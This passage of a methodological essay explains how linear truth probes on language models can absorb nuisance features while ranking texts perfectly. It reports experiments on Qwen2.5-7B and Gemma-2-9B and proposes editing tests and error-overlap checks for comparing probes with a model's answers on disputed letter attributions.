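Counting changed answers can miss a dependence that the scores would reveal. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short argument for this. Let T be 1 if a text has the property a probe should measure and 0 if not. Let N be the same for a nuisance, a different property that may go together with the first. A probe with the score

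T + αN

where α lies between 0 and 1, gives every text with T = 1 a score of at least 1 and every text with T = 0 a score of at most α. It ranks the texts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If α is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.9, editing the nuisance never changes an answer, yet it moves the score by 80 per cent of the usual gap between the two classes.

Klein measured that movement in real probes on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each task Klein fitted 70 linear probes, which differed in layer and fitting method, on training texts in which the nuisance matched the target 90 per cent of the time. Then came edits meant to change only the nuisance. People had written the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. Klein kept an edit only if two language models, acting as judges, found the target unchanged. The results below are for Qwen, for probes whose AUROC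 was within about 0.01 of the best:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edits kept | Movement, as a share of the gap between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 41% | 0.54–0.83 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 93% | 0.09–0.42 |
| Product reviews | Negative or positive | Use of "I" or "we" | 68% | 0.11–0.22 |
| Product reviews | Negative or positive | Use of "not" or "never" | 58% | 0.03–0.12 |

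Rewriting only what a review said about the food moved some "service" scores most of the way from bad service to good. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06. A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict its sensitivity to off-target edits like these. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 and changed sign between tasks. A proper response to the target did not predict this sensitivity either. The restaurant probes all responded fully when an edit changed the opinion of the service, but their sensitivity to the food ranged from about zero to 0.89.

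The training data caused most of this. In ordinary product reviews, words like "not" go together with negative opinions and "I" doesn't, but after training on matched data the probes typically absorbed "I" at least twice as strongly. When Klein trained on texts in which nuisance and target were unrelated, the net movement fell to within 0.08 of zero in every task except the restaurant reviews. A net movement near zero can hide changes in individual scores, which may move in opposite directions and cancel out. In the restaurant reviews, typical scores on Qwen moved by 0.25 when the net movement was 0.07.

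Klein also tried choosing probes by their performance on texts where target and nuisance conflict. Wherever the usual choice was sensitive, this reduced the movement by 0.02 to 0.15 and lowered average AUROC by at most 0.012. Adding probes from which Klein had removed the nuisance's direction helped more, reducing movement from 0.22 to 0.03 in the biographies on Qwen. But conflict cases can't be the only check, because a probe that tracked the exact reverse of the nuisance would get every one of them right.

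Klein's tasks did not target truth, and each tested only one nuisance variable. The two judges also often disagreed about which edits were sound. Still, the result is directly relevant to the letters, where ordinary training facts could easily link truth to what a confident speaker asserts. The researcher should record how much the scores move when she reverses the archivist's opinion, even if few answers change.

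### Choices made before the comparison

Other sources of agreement have to be removed when the methods are fitted, before anyone compares them:

| Choice | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fit each method on differently worded prompts | Agreement that comes from one wording | Rivals present in every wording |
| Take each method's labels from a different source, such as computed sums for one probe and archive records for another | Coincidences and mistakes peculiar to one set of labels | What informed people believe |
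| Choose the sign of CCS without looking at the model's answers | Agreement built in by the choice | Everything else CCS may have found |
| Keep one fitted probe for all conditions instead of refitting it | Differences caused by the refitting | Faults the probe had from the start |
| Include questions on which truth and a rival conflict | Rivals that matched truth on all the training data | Rivals nobody has listed |

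To test on different wording, the researcher would have to reserve whole templates for testing. A random split of the prompts isn't enough. Jayabahu points out that his own random split could put the same prompt configuration in both the training and the test set.

Campbell and Fiske describe a study that shows why one method's results shouldn't influence another's. Staff, teammates and the trainees themselves rated 124 trainee psychologists on 22 traits. The staff's and teammates' ratings agreed best. Both groups judged from the outside and averaged over three people, but the staff had also seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own. Campbell and Fiske therefore put most weight on the comparison between the teammates' ratings and the trainees' own, where agreement was lower. Choosing the sign of CCS by how well it matches the model's answers is the same mistake, because the answers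 then influence the CCS result.

When one of the methods is a language model acting as a judge, its provider matters too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how models describe themselves with how they behave. It used human ratings of behaviour as the main standard because a judge model might share the biases of the models it rates. It also barred judge models from rating models from the same provider.

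Besides their test with brackets, von Klinski and colleagues offer two ways to build conflict cases. In one, the prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one. In the other, the model plays a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but has no instruction to say so. Every earlier probe they tested failed at least one of the three tests. If two probes agreed on ordinary facts and on all three tests, their agreement would include cases where a probe that tracks truth could have disagreed with one that tracks probability, a character's belief or obedience.

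After the comparison, the researcher should report the errors on labelled questions separately. Suppose newly found documents settle the disputed attributions of 40 letters, and the probe is wrong on 10 of them and the model on 12. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about three letters, but the researcher finds eight. Reading those eight may suggest a rival explanation she hadn't considered. If seven of them involve a scribe who copied another's abbreviations, she can test that explanation with edits that add or remove the abbreviations.

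Disagreements are informative even without labels. When two methods disagree on a yes-no question, exactly one of them matches the archivist's opinion. If the probe and the model disagree on 80 questions, an even split would have the probe matching the archivist on 40. If it matches on 76, its answers depend on the archivist's opinion more than the model's answers do.

Some of the experts' scarce time has to go to a random sample of the 920 agreed answers, not just to the 80 disagreements. If the experts find the probe right on 60 of the 80 and the model right on the other 20, this shows that the probe is four percentage points more accurate over the 1,000 questions, but not whether any of the agreed answers are correct.

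### From labelled questions to the letters

Even if the methods share few errors on the labelled questions, there are several reasons to doubt that they err independently on the hundred letters.

Labelled questions are often easy, and methods that make few mistakes give little evidence about how their mistakes are related. If two methods are each right on 95 per cent of 400 questions, each makes 20 errors. If the errors are independent, the methods should share about one. Three shared errors would not prove dependence, since chance would produce three or more about 8 per cent of the time. Jayabahu's two probes made no errors on the ally trials but then contradicted each other on the rival trials.

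A dependence that does no harm on easy questions can also take over on hard ones. Take the earlier probe with α = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.9, and let the nuisance be the archivist's opinion. On easy questions the truth contributes 0 or 1 to the score. On the letters, where the model has only a faint idea of the answer, suppose it contributes 0.25 or 0.75:

| True answer | Archivist's opinion | Score, easy question | Score, disputed letter |
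|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 (no) | 0.25 (no) |
| Yes | No | 1 (yes) | 0.75 (no) |
| No | Yes | 0.8 (no) | 1.05 (yes) |
| Yes | Yes | 1.8 (yes) | 1.55 (yes) |

The probe gets every easy question right and gives the archivist's answer on every letter. A second probe of the same kind would share no errors with the first on the easy questions, because neither makes any, but would share all of the first probe's errors on the letters.

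The correct threshold for a probe's scores may change with the input. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, moving a probe from plain text to a chat format shifted its scores by a constant amount. If switching from textbook facts to disputed letters raised the scores of two probes, both would return "yes" too often and make the same mistakes.

The researcher can partly check for this by sorting her labelled questions by difficulty and seeing whether the share of common errors rises as they get harder. A flat trend would be encouraging, but the letters would still be harder than any of the labelled questions. The best labelled questions she could get are attributions that were disputed until documents found after the model's training settled them. Even these may differ from the attributions still in dispute, because the scribes who left such documents were perhaps the ones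 who wrote the most.

With the editing test, she doesn't have to extrapolate, because she can run it on the hundred letters themselves. If reversing the archivist's opinion changes three answers, a neutral rewording changes two, and the scores barely move, she has good evidence that her methods aren't tracking the archivist's opinion on the questions she cares about. They could still be tracking the scholars' opinions.
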